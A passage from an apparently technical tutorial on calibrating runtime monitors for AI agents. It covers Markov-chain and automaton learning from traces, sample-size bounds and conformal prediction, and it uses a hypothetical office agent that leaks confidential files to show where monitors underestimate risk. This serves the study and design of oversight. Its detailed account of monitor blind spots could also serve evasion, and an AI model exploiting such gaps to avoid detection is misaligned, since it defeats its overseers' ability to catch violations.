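| First file closed again | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 3.5–29.0% | 2.0% |
| Second file open | 20 | 4 | 20.0% | 5.7–43.7% | 4.8% |
| Second file closed again | 8 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0–36.9% | 2.0% |

The third row is probably the most useful for a monitor. After the agent closes its first file, the original chain's risk estimate returns to 2.0 per cent, its value at the start of the run, although the observed risk is six times as high. A monitor using the split chain could request human approval before the agent opens the second file.

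Splitting the states widens the intervals. A run can enter each of the split states only once, so the chain's risk for a state is the share of runs through that state that ended in V. This is the same as direct counting, with fewer runs for each estimate. Every split that makes the Markov assumption more plausible also reduces the pooling that was the reason for learning a chain.

### Learning the states from the traces

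Algorithms can also choose the states. *State merging* begins with a *prefix tree*, in which every distinct beginning of a trace has its own node, so nothing is forgotten. The algorithm then merges nodes that appear to have the same future. Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina's ALERGIA, from 1994, compares how often each next symbol follows two nodes. If a symbol follows the first node in a share f₁ of n₁ visits and the second in a share f₂ of n₂, the nodes count as different when

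|f₁ − f₂| > √(½ ln(2/γ)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

for at least one symbol, where γ is a small error probability that the user sets. Otherwise the algorithm goes on to compare their successors in the same way, and merges the nodes if it finds no difference.

Ignoring steps in which a file stays open, none of the 80 first openings in the office traces led to V and 4 of the 20 second openings did, a difference of 0.20. With γ = 0.005, the value that Cho and colleagues use, the threshold is 0.58, so ALERGIA would merge the first and second openings and lose the pattern. Bringing the threshold below 0.20 would take about 1,700 runs with the same proportions. The actual number would be higher, because the prefix tree would spread the first openings over many nodes with a few visits each.

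*k-Tails*, an older method, merges nodes whose possible continuations over the next k steps are identical. It ignores frequencies, and the result depends heavily on k. Cho and colleagues obtained 25 states with k = 1 and 1,544 with k = 2 from traces of agents operating a desktop computer.

The paper's own method is much simpler. It merges all nodes that the same symbol leads to, so the automaton has one state per symbol plus a starting state, or between 7 and 43 states on the twelve datasets. On average, the automaton can follow at least 99.7 per cent of a new trace. Building it takes about a tenth of a second or less. ALERGIA needs up to six times as many states, for example 149 compared with 25 on web-browsing traces.

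Cho and colleagues explain that with more data ALERGIA separates states that have the same structure but different probabilities, and they count the smaller automaton as an advantage. But a monitor that estimates risk often needs separate states because their probabilities differ. Merging by the last symbol would always put the office agent's first and second openings in the same state, however many runs the tester recorded.

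Another step in the method is worse for rare violations because, to remove one-off digressions, it deletes any transition that occurs only once across all the traces, unless the state has no other continuation. If only one of the 200 office runs had moved from C to V, this step would have deleted the violation from the automaton.

The compact automaton predicted failed tasks well. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as how often a run visits each state and how improbable its steps are. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one; guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.94 on held-out runs and 0.89 on a benchmark of safe and unsafe runs. Features from ALERGIA's automata did worse on eight of nine datasets, so in these tests more data per state helped more than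 finer distinctions.

Prediction during a run was harder. On traces of the coding agent SWE-agent, a simple monitor raised its alarm after 32 per cent of the run on average and reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84 per cent of the runs failed. On AUROC, where flagging every run gains no advantage, the automaton's features reached 0.66 a quarter of the way through a run.

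A single automaton built from the traces of four language models on the same customer-service tasks could follow each model's traces, because the models used the same tools in similar orders. The probabilities carried over less well. The average AUROC for predicting failures fell from 0.88 to 0.79 when the features came from a different model's traces. A company that changes its model may therefore be able to keep the states but should re-estimate the probabilities.

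### Splitting states with a decision tree

TriCEGAR works in the opposite direction from state merging. It begins with all recorded situations in one group and divides them by predicates, such as "more than three files written" or "tests passed". At each point it chooses the predicate that most reduces the uncertainty about which tool the agent will call next. The measure is *information gain*,

IG = H(B) − (|B₁|/|B|) H(B₁) − (|B₀|/|B|) H(B₀),

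where B is the group, B₁ and B₀ are the parts in which the predicate is true and false, and H is the entropy of the next tool in bits. Suppose the next tool is "send" in 50 of 100 situations and "edit" in the other 50, so the entropy is 1 bit. A predicate that divides them into one group with 45 sends and 5 edits and another with the reverse leaves 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. The process stops when no predicate gains enough, and the final groups become the states.

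The next tool is a convenient prediction target because every log contains it, but predicting it is not the same as predicting risk. The office agent uses the same tool to write to a colleague and to a competitor. If the agent sends equally often after opening one file and after opening two, the number of files opened so far gives no information gain, and the tree will not split on it.

The paper also describes a second stage, which would use *counterexamples* to refine the states. The model checker searches the learned model for a path that breaks the rule, and the software checks whether the recorded traces contain that path. If none does, the model has probably merged situations that differ, and the software splits the state where the path departs from the traces.

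This could work very well on the office agent. The shortest bad path in the original chain is W, C, V, which is a violation with the first file open. No recorded run contains such a violation, so the search would lead directly to C. However, the split would again depend on the next tool, and a path missing from the traces may be rare rather than impossible.

Koohestani and colleagues have not yet implemented this stage. They tested the first stage on an agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 normal traces and 1,000 with artificial anomalies, such as extreme lengths or an unusual balance of reads and writes. The software detected both kinds but raised many false alarms about the balance, which they interpret as a sign that some states are too broad. They report no detection or false-alarm rates.

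### Leaving the choice of tool open

AgentGuard and TriCEGAR learn a *Markov decision process*, which, unlike a Markov chain, separates the agent's choice of tool from the result of using it. For each state and tool, the software counts how often each next state follows. The process has no probabilities for the choice of tool. The model checker Storm then calculates the highest or lowest probability of an outcome over all possible ways of choosing tools.

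AgentGuard updates these counts while the agent runs and calls Storm periodically, so the model can track changes in the agent's behaviour. Koohestani uses the repair agent as an example. After forming a hypothesis, it searches the code in 75 per cent of cases and looks for similar calls in the other 25. These percentages describe the agent's choice of tool, which a decision process leaves unspecified. The paper presents the software as a proof of concept and reports no measurements of how accurate its probabilities are.

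Leaving the choice open can make the answer useless. From W or C, the office agent could always close its files and finish, so its lowest possible risk is 0. It could also keep sending messages with a confidential file open until one goes outside the company, so its highest possible risk is 1. Neither figure helps estimate the risk of an agent whose actual behaviour leads to a violation in 2 per cent of runs.

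TriCEGAR calculates the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. Both are best cases, although the paper describes such bounds as conservative risk indicators. A warning based on the lowest probability of failure goes off only when failure is likely whatever the agent does next, which for the office agent happens only after the violation. A conservative monitor would have to use the highest probability of failure, or a Markov chain that includes how often the agent chooses each action.

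TriCEGAR's anomaly detector has a related limitation. It multiplies the probabilities of the results along a run and raises an alarm if the product is unusually low compared with earlier runs at the same step. The product leaves out the probability of choosing each tool, so a run of strange choices with ordinary results can look normal.

### Choosing which situations to sample

With passive learning, the tester sees a second file opened only 20 times because the agent rarely opens two files. In *query-based* learning, the algorithm selects the situations it needs to observe. The classic example is Dana Angluin's L* (1987), which uses queries to check whether the system can produce particular sequences and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Cho and colleagues rule out query-based learning for recorded traces, since new queries cannot be run on a log. For a Markov decision process, a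 query means running a chosen sequence of inputs many times and comparing the frequencies of the results.

A tester of the office agent could write 200 tasks that each need two confidential files. If the agent opened both every time and the estimated risk was again 20 per cent, the exact interval would narrow from 6–44 to about 15–26 per cent. However, the tester controls only the tasks and incoming messages, so they can make a second opening likely but cannot force the agent to do it. Adding the new data to the old chain also relies again on the Markov assumption, here that the agent behaves the same way in this state on the new tasks as on ordinary ones.

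### Hidden states and interval models

Sometimes the trace does not record the state that matters. A *hidden Markov model* has unobserved states that follow a Markov chain and produce observations with certain probabilities. The monitor uses the observations so far to calculate how likely each hidden state is, then averages the risk over the states, weighted by these probabilities. For the office agent, a hidden state could be that its draft contains material from a confidential file, which the log shows only indirectly.

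*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) replaces each transition probability with an interval. The monitor calculates the highest risk that any probabilities within the intervals allow. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, this risk is never lower than the risk a monitor with the true model would report.

To learn an interval, the software starts with an almost unrestricted one and a *strength* n, the number of imaginary observations behind it. Let N be the number of new visits to a state, and k the number that lead to a given successor. If the observed frequencies agree with the old intervals, each end I of the interval moves to (nI + k)/(n + N). If they disagree, the software uses a smaller n so that the new data count for more.

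For the office agent's move from C to V, the interval starts at 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, with n = 10. After 4 violations in 200 steps, it narrows to 1.9 to 6.7 per cent. For a state with five visits and no violations, the upper end would still be about 67 per cent, so a monitor that assumes the worst would treat the state as dangerous.

These intervals are not confidence intervals. With 40 violations in 2,000 steps, the same calculation gives 2.0 to 2.5 per cent, while the exact 95 per cent interval is 1.4 to 2.7. The learned interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so with more data the interval can become too narrow to reflect the sampling error. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples tends to infinity, but this does not show how reliable they are for a finite sample.

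*Conformance testing* directs sampling to where it is needed. The software calculates the lowest and highest risk for each test trace. If the average gap between the two is too wide, it samples more paths that resemble the traces with the widest gaps, updates the intervals and repeats the test. In a simulation of two robots avoiding each other, with some variables withheld from the learner, this reduced the average distance to the ideal monitor's risk from 0.075 to 0.047. In a simulated airport landing it made little difference (0.014 and 0.012).

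The intervals had a clearer effect on the direction of the errors. In another version of the robot simulation, a hidden Markov model with single probabilities underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, while the interval model almost always overestimated it and raised more false alarms. When the researchers withheld variables from a model of the board game snakes and ladders, even the interval model underestimated the risk on some traces. The convergence proof does not cover such cases, because it assumes that the learner has the right states.

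All the tests used simulated systems whose states the researchers could list from domain knowledge. On the two largest, with about 10,800 and 21,500 states, every method produced risks far from the ideal. Nobody has a comparable list of states for an agent built on a language model. Drawing extra paths near a doubtful trace also requires a simulator that takes little compute to run.

### Testing whether the chain fits

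A tester can check a learned chain against the traces before relying on it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two tests for TraceToChain, which clusters similar steps into states and then counts transitions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the lengths of successful runs, in steps, with those the chain predicts. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares the chain with a second-order version, in which the next step also depends on the previous state, and penalises the extra parameters. TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes both tests.

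The paper's main test used synthetic traces rather than recordings of real agents. For each of seven agent frameworks, the researchers generated 400 traces from a Markov chain, added some noise, fitted the model to half of the traces and tested it on the other half. The paper reports that the fitted chain passed for all seven frameworks. The lowest p-value on the held-out traces was 0.78, and the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never more than 5.3 percentage points from the observed share. The result shows that the software can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but, as the paper notes, it does not prove that real agents' traces are Markov.

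Passing a test would not prove this for real traces either. A high p-value means only that the data do not clearly contradict the chain in the respect the test examines. In the paper, for example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the first-order chain on any of 15 sets of traces from a second-order process, although the chain was wrong for all of them. The AIC rejected it every time.

Both tests could miss the office agent's problem. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the successful runs, so it ignores the four violations. A second-order chain can distinguish a file that the agent has just opened from one that was already open a step earlier, but it can't distinguish a first file from a second, because the two latest states are W, C or C, C for either file. The roughly 1 in 800 probability calculated earlier came from a comparison designed to test this suspicion.

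Evidence from real traces also suggests that the last symbol alone is not enough. Cho and colleagues measured how well different methods predict the next step, in bits of *cross-entropy* (lower is better). Across five datasets, a method that uses only the overall frequency of each symbol averaged 2.44 bits, and one that uses the current state of their automaton averaged 0.93. The best method, which also uses the seven previous steps, averaged 0.73. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 18, 52 and 60 per cent for the step that actually follows.

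If the current state contained everything relevant, the earlier steps could not have improved the prediction. But that improvement may not matter for risk. When Cho and colleagues added one more step of history to their failure predictor, the average AUROC fell by 0.021, perhaps because each combination then had less data. A chain can therefore be wrong about the next step and still be useful, so it makes more sense to test its risk estimates directly. A tester can select held-out runs with a history that might matter and compare the number of violations in them with the number the chain predicts.

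### Whether to learn a model at all

The alternative to learning a model is to sample the system directly. In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2017), Jingyi Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two methods and found that the benefit of learning was sometimes limited. For the office agent, the two methods give the same risk estimate at the start of a run and nearly the same estimate with the first file open (5.0 and 4.8 per cent). Both methods depend on the same four violations, so pooling the other 1,196 steps does little to make the estimates more certain.

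When some runs hit a time limit, direct counting gives only a range of possible failure rates. TraceToChain includes the steps of these runs up to the limit when it fits the chain, then uses the chain to predict how they would have ended. This gives a single estimate, which is too low if long runs become riskier in a way that the chain's states do not capture.

Learning a model helps most when a violation combines several steps that are individually common. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the agent has a confidential file open in 20 per cent, a stranger writes in 5 per cent, and the agent replies to one stranger in ten. If these are independent, about one run in 1,000 will contain a reply to a stranger with a file open, and the sample has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. In that case, direct counting would estimate the risk as zero. A model could still estimate it from about 200 runs with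 an open file and 50 messages from strangers, five of which received a reply.

That estimate is correct only if the agent replies to strangers as often when a confidential file is open as when none is. The agent may be more careful when one is open, or the stranger may be writing because he wants the file. The traces contain only about ten cases in which both happen, too few to show whether the agent behaves differently.

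## How many traces a learned Markov chain needs

Even if a tester has chosen states so that the agent's next step depends only on the current state, the transition probabilities are still estimated from a limited sample of traces. A tiny error in one of these probabilities can cause a large error in the estimated risk of ever reaching V.

### From transition errors to risk errors

An agent that checks a mailbox for new mail once a second might, at each step, move to V with probability 0.00001, move to F with the same probability, and otherwise stay where it is. The two exits are equally likely, so the risk of a violation is one half. If the probability of moving to V were 0.00002, the risk would be two thirds. An error of 0.00001 in the probability for a single step therefore changes the estimated risk for the whole run by 17 percentage points.

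This happens because the agent spends 50,000 steps on average in the same state, and the error counts at every one of them. In general, let P and P′ be two chains with risks r and r′, and let N(s) be the average number of steps that a run of P spends in state s. The risks at the start differ by

r′(start) − r(start) = Σₛ N(s) · Σₜ (P′(s, t) − P(s, t)) · r′(t)

For the mailbox agent, this is 50,000 × 0.00001 × (1 − 2/3) = 1/6. The office agent of the previous section spends an average of only one step per run in C, so raising its probability of moving from C to V by one percentage point raises the risk at the start by less than one percentage point.

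### Conditioning

Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, measure this sensitivity with a number they call the *conditioning* of the chain, or Cond. It is defined over the group of states from which V is still possible, excluding V itself. A run leaves this group when it reaches V or a state from which V is impossible. Each state in the group has a probability that a run starting there leaves the group within ℓ steps. Cond is the smallest of these probabilities, and ℓ is the smallest number of steps for which Cond is above zero.

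Now suppose that the true chain and the learned chain allow the same transitions, and that the absolute errors in the probabilities out of any one state add up to at most η. Then

|true risk − learned risk| < ℓ · η / Cond

The office agent leaves the group {W, C} with probability 0.14 per step from W and 0.30 from C. The conditioning is therefore 0.14, and the bound multiplies transition errors by about 7. For the mailbox agent, the conditioning is 0.00002 and the factor is 50,000. The paper shows that the bound is only twice the actual error on an example of this shape.

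The formula is symmetric in the two chains, so a tester can calculate the conditioning on the learned chain. The proof also bounds the largest error over all starting states, so the bound applies to both risks a monitor needs, the risk from C and the risk from W.

### A guarantee for every CTL formula

*Computation tree logic* (CTL) is a branching-time logic whose formulas describe what is possible or inevitable from a state, such as "from here, the agent can still finish without a violation". Whether a state satisfies such a formula depends only on which transitions exist, not on their probabilities. The probability of any CTL condition on a run therefore reduces to the probability of reaching one set of states while staying inside another. A chain has only finitely many such pairs of sets, so a bound for the worst pair covers every formula, including those written after the data is collected.

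The guarantee excludes formulas that contain a probability threshold, because a small error in the estimate can reverse the answer. For example, a state with a true risk of 5.1 per cent would wrongly satisfy "the risk is below 5 per cent" if its risk were estimated at 4.9 per cent.

Let nᵢ be the number of recorded steps out of state i, m the number of states with more than one successor, and B the largest value of ℓ/Cond over all target sets. Bazille and colleagues let the tester stop sampling when every such state satisfies

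nᵢ ≥ (1.1 · B)² · H(ε, δ/m)

where, for an estimated transition probability p̂,

H(ε, δ) = (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) · [¼ − (|½ − p̂| − ⅔ε)²]

H is related to the Okamoto bound but needs fewer samples when p̂ is far from one half. For state i, the tester uses the largest H among the outgoing transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned chain then gives every CTL formula a probability within ε of the true one. The factor 1.1 allows for Laplace smoothing, which the method requires.

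For the office agent, B is 1/0.14. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 13,300 steps out of C, which means about 13,300 runs. A margin of one percentage point requires about 1.35 million runs.

The sampling step of the published proof bounds the largest error among the transitions out of a state, but the proof later uses this as a bound on the sum of those errors. This is harmless for a state with two successors, because the conditioning bound has a factor of 2 to spare. For k successors, replacing H(ε, δ/m) with ln((2ᵏ − 2)m/δ)/(2ε²) is a safe repair, which raises the requirement for C from about 13,300 steps to about 19,500.

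The other problem is with a refined conditioning, which ignores states that reach the target with probability 1. This is correct if the formula is only about whether the agent ever reaches the target. If the mailbox agent starts a new task after every violation and every finish, it eventually reaches V with probability 1, so the refined conditioning is perfect. But reaching V *before* F can also be written as a CTL formula, and its probability still jumps from one half to two thirds when one transition probability changes by 0.00001. A tester should use the original definition of conditioning for formulas like this.

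The paper's experiments use the refined version. On four of five small systems, the guarantee for all of CTL took between 4.3 and 7 times as many observed steps as the guarantee for a single property. Those ratios are probably too low for conditions of the form "V before F". The fifth system, which models nine components that fail and are repaired, took far longer. Some of the formulas concern what happens after all nine have failed, and that state rarely appears in the observed steps.

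### One fixed rule

A company that cares about only one rule can get a guarantee from far fewer traces. Bazille and colleagues consider the probability that a system reaches a failure state before it returns to its starting state. This applies to the office agent if finishing a task counts as returning to the start. The tester estimates the transition probabilities by counting, without smoothing, and stops when the number of complete runs reaches H(ε, δ), where p̂ is the observed share of failures.

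This formula does not include the conditioning because the fitted chain's risk at the start equals the observed share of violations (see the previous section). The office agent, with an observed rate of 2 per cent and a margin of one percentage point, needs about 1,900 runs. The mailbox agent, with a margin of ten percentage points, needs about 180 complete runs, or some 9 million steps. Meeting the condition for all of CTL would require roughly 140 billion steps.

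The researchers checked the guarantee by repeating the procedure 1,000 times on each of two three-state systems, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The error was below ε 999 times on one system and 995 times on the other, and the guarantee requires 950. They could also apply the method to models with up to billions of states, because states that runs almost never visit hardly affect the answer.

This guarantee covers only the starting state. From other states, the chain's risk does not in general equal the observed share, so 1,900 runs provide little evidence about the accuracy of the monitor's risk estimate once a confidential file is open. If the process is Markov, the tester can treat the first entry into C in each run as the start of a fresh run and apply the bound to these fresh runs. The office traces contain 80 of them. To cover all m states at once, the tester divides δ by m.

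### Linear temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes the order of events along a single run. Bazille and colleagues prove that no learning method can guarantee an error of at most ε for every LTL formula from a finite sample. One slightly wrong transition can break this guarantee, because an LTL formula can describe patterns of any length.

More data shrinks a learner's error, but a longer LTL formula can always magnify the error that remains. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51. In a million tosses, the first almost never gives more than 505,000 heads and the second almost always does. LTL can express "more than 505,000 heads in the first million tosses", though only as an enormous formula. A learner that mistakes one coin for the other is wrong by 0.01 about the probability of heads on each toss, but by nearly 1 about the probability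 that this formula holds.

The proof assumes no limit on the length of runs. If runs are short, a simple calculation also bounds the error for LTL properties. Let e(s) be the learned chain's largest error in the probability of any set of next states from s, and let N(s) be the average number of steps a run spends in s. The chain's error in the probability of any property of complete runs is then at most Σₛ N(s) · e(s). The office agent spends five steps per run in W and one in C. With roughly 3,000 runs, the learned probability of every property of a complete run would be within ten percentage points of the true value at 95 per cent confidence, whatever logic expresses the property.

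When runs are infinite, a learner can fail even on a single formula. An agent that enters V with probability one in a billion at each step will almost surely break the rule "never V" at some point, while an agent that enters V with probability zero never will. No realistic sample can distinguish the two cases. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves a related result, that no reinforcement learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after finitely many interactions if the LTL objective cannot be decided within any finite horizon.

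### Transitions that never appear in the sample

If a transition has a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of not seeing it in 200 visits to its source state is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If a larger chain has 20 such transitions, each from a different state visited 200 times, the chance of missing at least one is about 94 per cent.

If the sample misses a transition, the error in the estimated risk depends on how long the agent stays in the state where that transition starts. If the office agent's true probability of moving from C to V were 1 per cent and the sample contained no such move, the estimated risk at the start would be 0 instead of about 1 per cent. If a sample of the mailbox agent's steps contained no move to V, the estimate would be 0 instead of one half.

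The guarantee for CTL avoids this by assuming that the tester knows which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities, and applies Laplace smoothing to all of them. Bazille and colleagues also provide a rule for the smoothing constant. For a state with n visits, k possible successors and c visits to the most frequent successor, the constant is

n² · ε / (10 · k² · c)

This keeps the total shift from smoothing below a tenth of ε. For C in the office traces, with n = 200, k = 4, c = 100 and ε = 0.01, the smoothing constant is 0.025 instead of the usual 1.

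The assumption is reasonable for a machine whose designers know how it can fail but not how often. Nobody has a list of the ways an agent built on a language model can fail, and allowing every transition would include impossible ones, such as the office agent's move from W to V.

Some methods assume instead that every possible transition has a probability of at least q, where q is known. With q = 0.01 and the office chain's seven transitions, 492 visits to each state would be enough to observe all seven with probability at least 95 per cent. This assumption is also hard to defend, because a language model assigns very small probabilities to a huge number of possible outputs.

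Without an assumption of this kind, the worst-case error in estimating a chain's transition probabilities does not shrink with more data. *On Learning Markov Chains* (Hao, Orlitsky and Pichapati, 2018) compares two tasks for a chain with k states observed over n steps. The first is predicting the next step. Its best achievable worst-case error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log log n)/n, because states that the learner has rarely seen are also unlikely to come up next. The second is estimating the probabilities out of every state. Its worst-case error stays at log k for every n, the same as if the learner gave all k states equal probability. A monitor has to do the second, harder task, because the states just before a violation are usually rare.

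### One long run instead of many short ones

Some agents never restart, so the tester has one long trace, whose steps are not independent. *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) shows that the sample size then depends on two properties of the unknown chain. These are π, the share of steps the chain spends in its rarest state, and the *pseudo-spectral gap* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how quickly the effect of the starting state fades.

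An extended version, Wolfer and Kontorovich's *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space* (2018), gives the bounds in detail. Suppose the absolute errors in the probabilities out of each of d states should add up to less than ε. Leaving out logarithms and constant factors, a run of

d/(ε²π) + 1/(γπ)

steps is enough, and no method can always manage with fewer than d/(ε²π) + d/γ. The theorem does not specify the constants, so it shows how the requirement grows but does not give a number of steps.

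The rarest state matters because the tester has to wait until it has been visited often enough. If the office agent began a new task after every run, the 200 runs would form one trace of 1,400 steps, counting the final states. Four of those steps are visits to V, so at that rate 1,000 visits would take about 350,000 steps. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other, which is true of the office agent only if it restarts after V and F.

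The pseudo-spectral gap matters when an agent stays in one kind of behaviour for a long time. Suppose an agent alternates between a careful and a careless phase, switching with probability 0.001 at each step. The gap is then about 0.004, and the agent switches only about ten times in 10,000 steps.

Many short runs avoid this dependence, but estimates from them can be wrong for an agent that never restarts. If the tester starts this agent 200 times in the careful phase and stops each run after 50 steps, only about 5 per cent of the runs will reach the careless phase. In continuous use, the agent spends half its time there. Test runs should therefore have the same length and restarts as deployment runs.

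A tester does not know π or γ in advance, but can compute confidence intervals for both from the same trace, as *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) shows. This can take a lot of data. The paper's upper bound on the trace length needed to estimate γ to a given relative accuracy grows with 1/γ³, so halving γ multiplies the bound by eight.

### PAC-Bayes bounds computed from the data

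A *PAC-Bayes bound* limits the average loss of a predictor that the tester selected using the same data. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for Markov chains contained constants, such as γ, that are unknown in practice. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan and Alquier, 2026) replaces γ with an estimate from the trace, which makes the whole bound computable when the number of states is finite.

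In the simplest case, the tester picks the best of M predictors on a trace of n steps, with losses between 0 and 1. The true average loss then exceeds the observed loss by at most about

√(8 · ln(M/δ) / (γn))

The paper describes γn as an effective sample size. For the agent with two phases, 10,000 steps give an effective sample size of about 40. With M = 20, n = 10,000, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 11 percentage points, including some slack that the theorem requires. Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 1.7 points for 10,000 independent observations.

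In simulations with 4 to 100 states and up to 10,000 steps, the bounds computed with the estimated and true gaps were very close, except on short traces, where both were too large to be useful. However, the slack in these experiments was so low that the theorem would require millions of steps. The results therefore show that the two bounds are close, but not that the guarantee holds at these trace lengths.

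With the new bounds, one can certify a monitor's next-step predictor from one long log without guessing how quickly the agent's past stops affecting its behaviour. The bounds do not limit the error in the estimated risk of reaching V, because a predictor that is wrong on 1 per cent of steps could be wrong on every step that leads to a violation.

The method also needs a finite list of states. *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (Karagulyan, Kasprzak and Alquier, 2026) extends it to states described by d numbers between 0 and 1, provided the transition probabilities vary smoothly, but the resulting confidence intervals are no longer strictly valid for finite samples. The estimation error also shrinks slowly when d is large. For d = 10, halving it takes about 64 times as many steps.

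### Guarantees when the states are unknown

All these results take the states as given. When an algorithm must also find the states, the known guarantees need further assumptions. Alexander Clark and Franck Thollard proved the standard result in 2004 for *probabilistic deterministic finite automata*, in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Their algorithm needs only polynomially many traces to learn a distribution over whole traces that is close to the true one. They assume upper limits on the number of states and on the expected remaining length of a trace from any state.

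They also assume that the states are *distinguishable*, meaning that for any two states, the probability of some continuation differs by at least μ. Suppose two states of an agent differ only in the chance that the next step breaks the rule, which is 2 per cent in one and 0.1 per cent in the other. Then μ is at most about 0.02, and a general test for differences of that size needs on the order of 1/μ², or 2,500, visits to each state. The distinctions that matter most for monitoring can therefore be among those that need the most data to learn.

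Without distinguishability, the difficulty is computational as well as statistical. Michael Kearns and colleagues showed in 1994 that learning these automata in general is at least as hard as the *noisy parity* problem. In an example of this problem, each trace has 100 random bits followed by a final bit that usually, but not always, shows correctly whether a secret selection of the 100 contains an odd number of ones. An automaton with about 200 states can produce such traces, because it only has to track the position and whether the count so far is odd or even.

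A few hundred or a few thousand traces, depending on the noise, contain enough information to identify the secret selection. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the right one. Clark and Thollard's assumption excludes this case. Early in the trace, the "odd" and "even" states differ only in the probabilities of very long continuations, each almost impossible, so μ is close to zero. Real agents probably don't behave like this, but a guarantee for all automata would have to cover this case.

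### Estimation error and abstraction error

The bounds for learned chains and automata limit the error from having too few traces, but they assume that the abstracted process is a chain or automaton of the stated kind, so they don't cover error from a wrong abstraction. If the office agent kept breaking the rule only when a second file was open, the chain's risk estimate for that situation would stay near 4.8 per cent even after a million runs, far below the observed 20 per cent, while the calculated margin of error would shrink almost to zero.

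The guarantee for one fixed rule from the start of the run is an exception. It requires only that the runs be independent, because it uses the observed share of violations and does not rely on the Markov assumption.

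## Calibrating a predictive monitor with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction accounts for mistakes in the choice of states, which the bounds on a learned chain's estimation error do not cover. The errors it measures on the calibration set combine the effects of a small training sample, a poor abstraction and the agent's own randomness, so the tester does not have to estimate each effect separately.

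### The procedure

Suppose the office agent also has to finish every task within 30 minutes. The robustness value of a run is 30 minus the number of minutes it took. Assume that every run takes at least five minutes, and that a neural network forecasts the run's total time at the five-minute mark.

The method measures the forecast error in each run with one number, the *nonconformity score*. Here it is the forecast robustness minus the actual robustness. If the network forecasts 22 minutes and the run takes 25, the forecast robustness is 8, the actual robustness is 5 and the score is 3. A positive score means the forecast was too optimistic, which can cause a false "satisfied".

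*Split conformal prediction* then works as follows.

1. Divide the recorded runs at random into a training set and a calibration set of n runs.
2. Train the predictor on the training set and leave it unchanged from then on.
3. Choose α and calculate the score of each calibration run.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The margin C is the kth smallest score, or infinity if k is greater than n.
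5. In a new run, report "satisfied" if the forecast robustness minus C is above zero, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

For n = 200 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 190.95, so C is the 191st smallest score. If that score is 6 minutes, the monitor reports "satisfied" whenever the network forecasts less than 24 minutes. To report "violated" as well, the monitor needs a second margin for forecasts that are too high.

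The proof that C works, which the survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives in full, uses only the ranks of the scores. Suppose we sort the new run's score together with the n calibration scores. If the runs are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places. It is at most C exactly when it is in one of the first k places, which has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at least 1 − α, and ties can only increase it.

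In the example, the coverage is 191/201, or 95.02 per cent. Taking the 190th score, because 190 is 95 per cent of 200, would give only 190/201, or 94.5 per cent. The survey also gives an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) for continuous scores, so with 200 scores the coverage exceeds the target by less than half a percentage point.

The proof holds for any predictor. An inaccurate network still gets 95 per cent coverage, but its large errors make C large, so the monitor almost always reports "inconclusive".

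### The smallest useful calibration set

The margin is finite only if k is at most n. This requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which simplifies to

n ≥ 1/α − 1

For α = 0.05 the tester needs at least 19 runs, and for α = 0.001 at least 999. With 10 runs and α = 0.05, k is 11, but there are only ten scores. Using the largest score instead gives a coverage of 10/11, or 91 per cent. An infinite margin satisfies the guarantee, but the monitor can then never report "satisfied".

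With only 19 runs, the bare minimum, the margin is the largest error from those runs, so a single strange run can make the monitor useless until the tester recalibrates it.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

A tester can calculate how likely a calibration set is to give coverage below the target. For continuous scores from independent runs, the coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever the predictor.

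For n = 200 and α = 0.05, coverage across calibration sets has a mean of 95.0 per cent and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Nine out of ten calibration sets give a coverage between about 92 and 97 per cent, and roughly 45 per cent give less than the nominal 95 per cent. With 19 runs, the standard deviation is 4.8 points, and about one set in seven gives a coverage below 90 per cent.

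A tester can turn this into a PAC guarantee by choosing a larger k. The probability that the coverage falls below 1 − α equals the probability of at most n − k errors in n calibration runs, if each run has an error with probability α. For n = 200 and α = 0.05, taking the 196th score instead of the 191st reduces this probability from about 45 to under 3 per cent. The company can then claim at least 95 per cent coverage with δ = 0.05, but the margin is wider. The survey calls this *calibration-conditional* coverage.

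The smallest calibration set is also about three times as large:

| α | Smallest n, marginal coverage | Smallest n, PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

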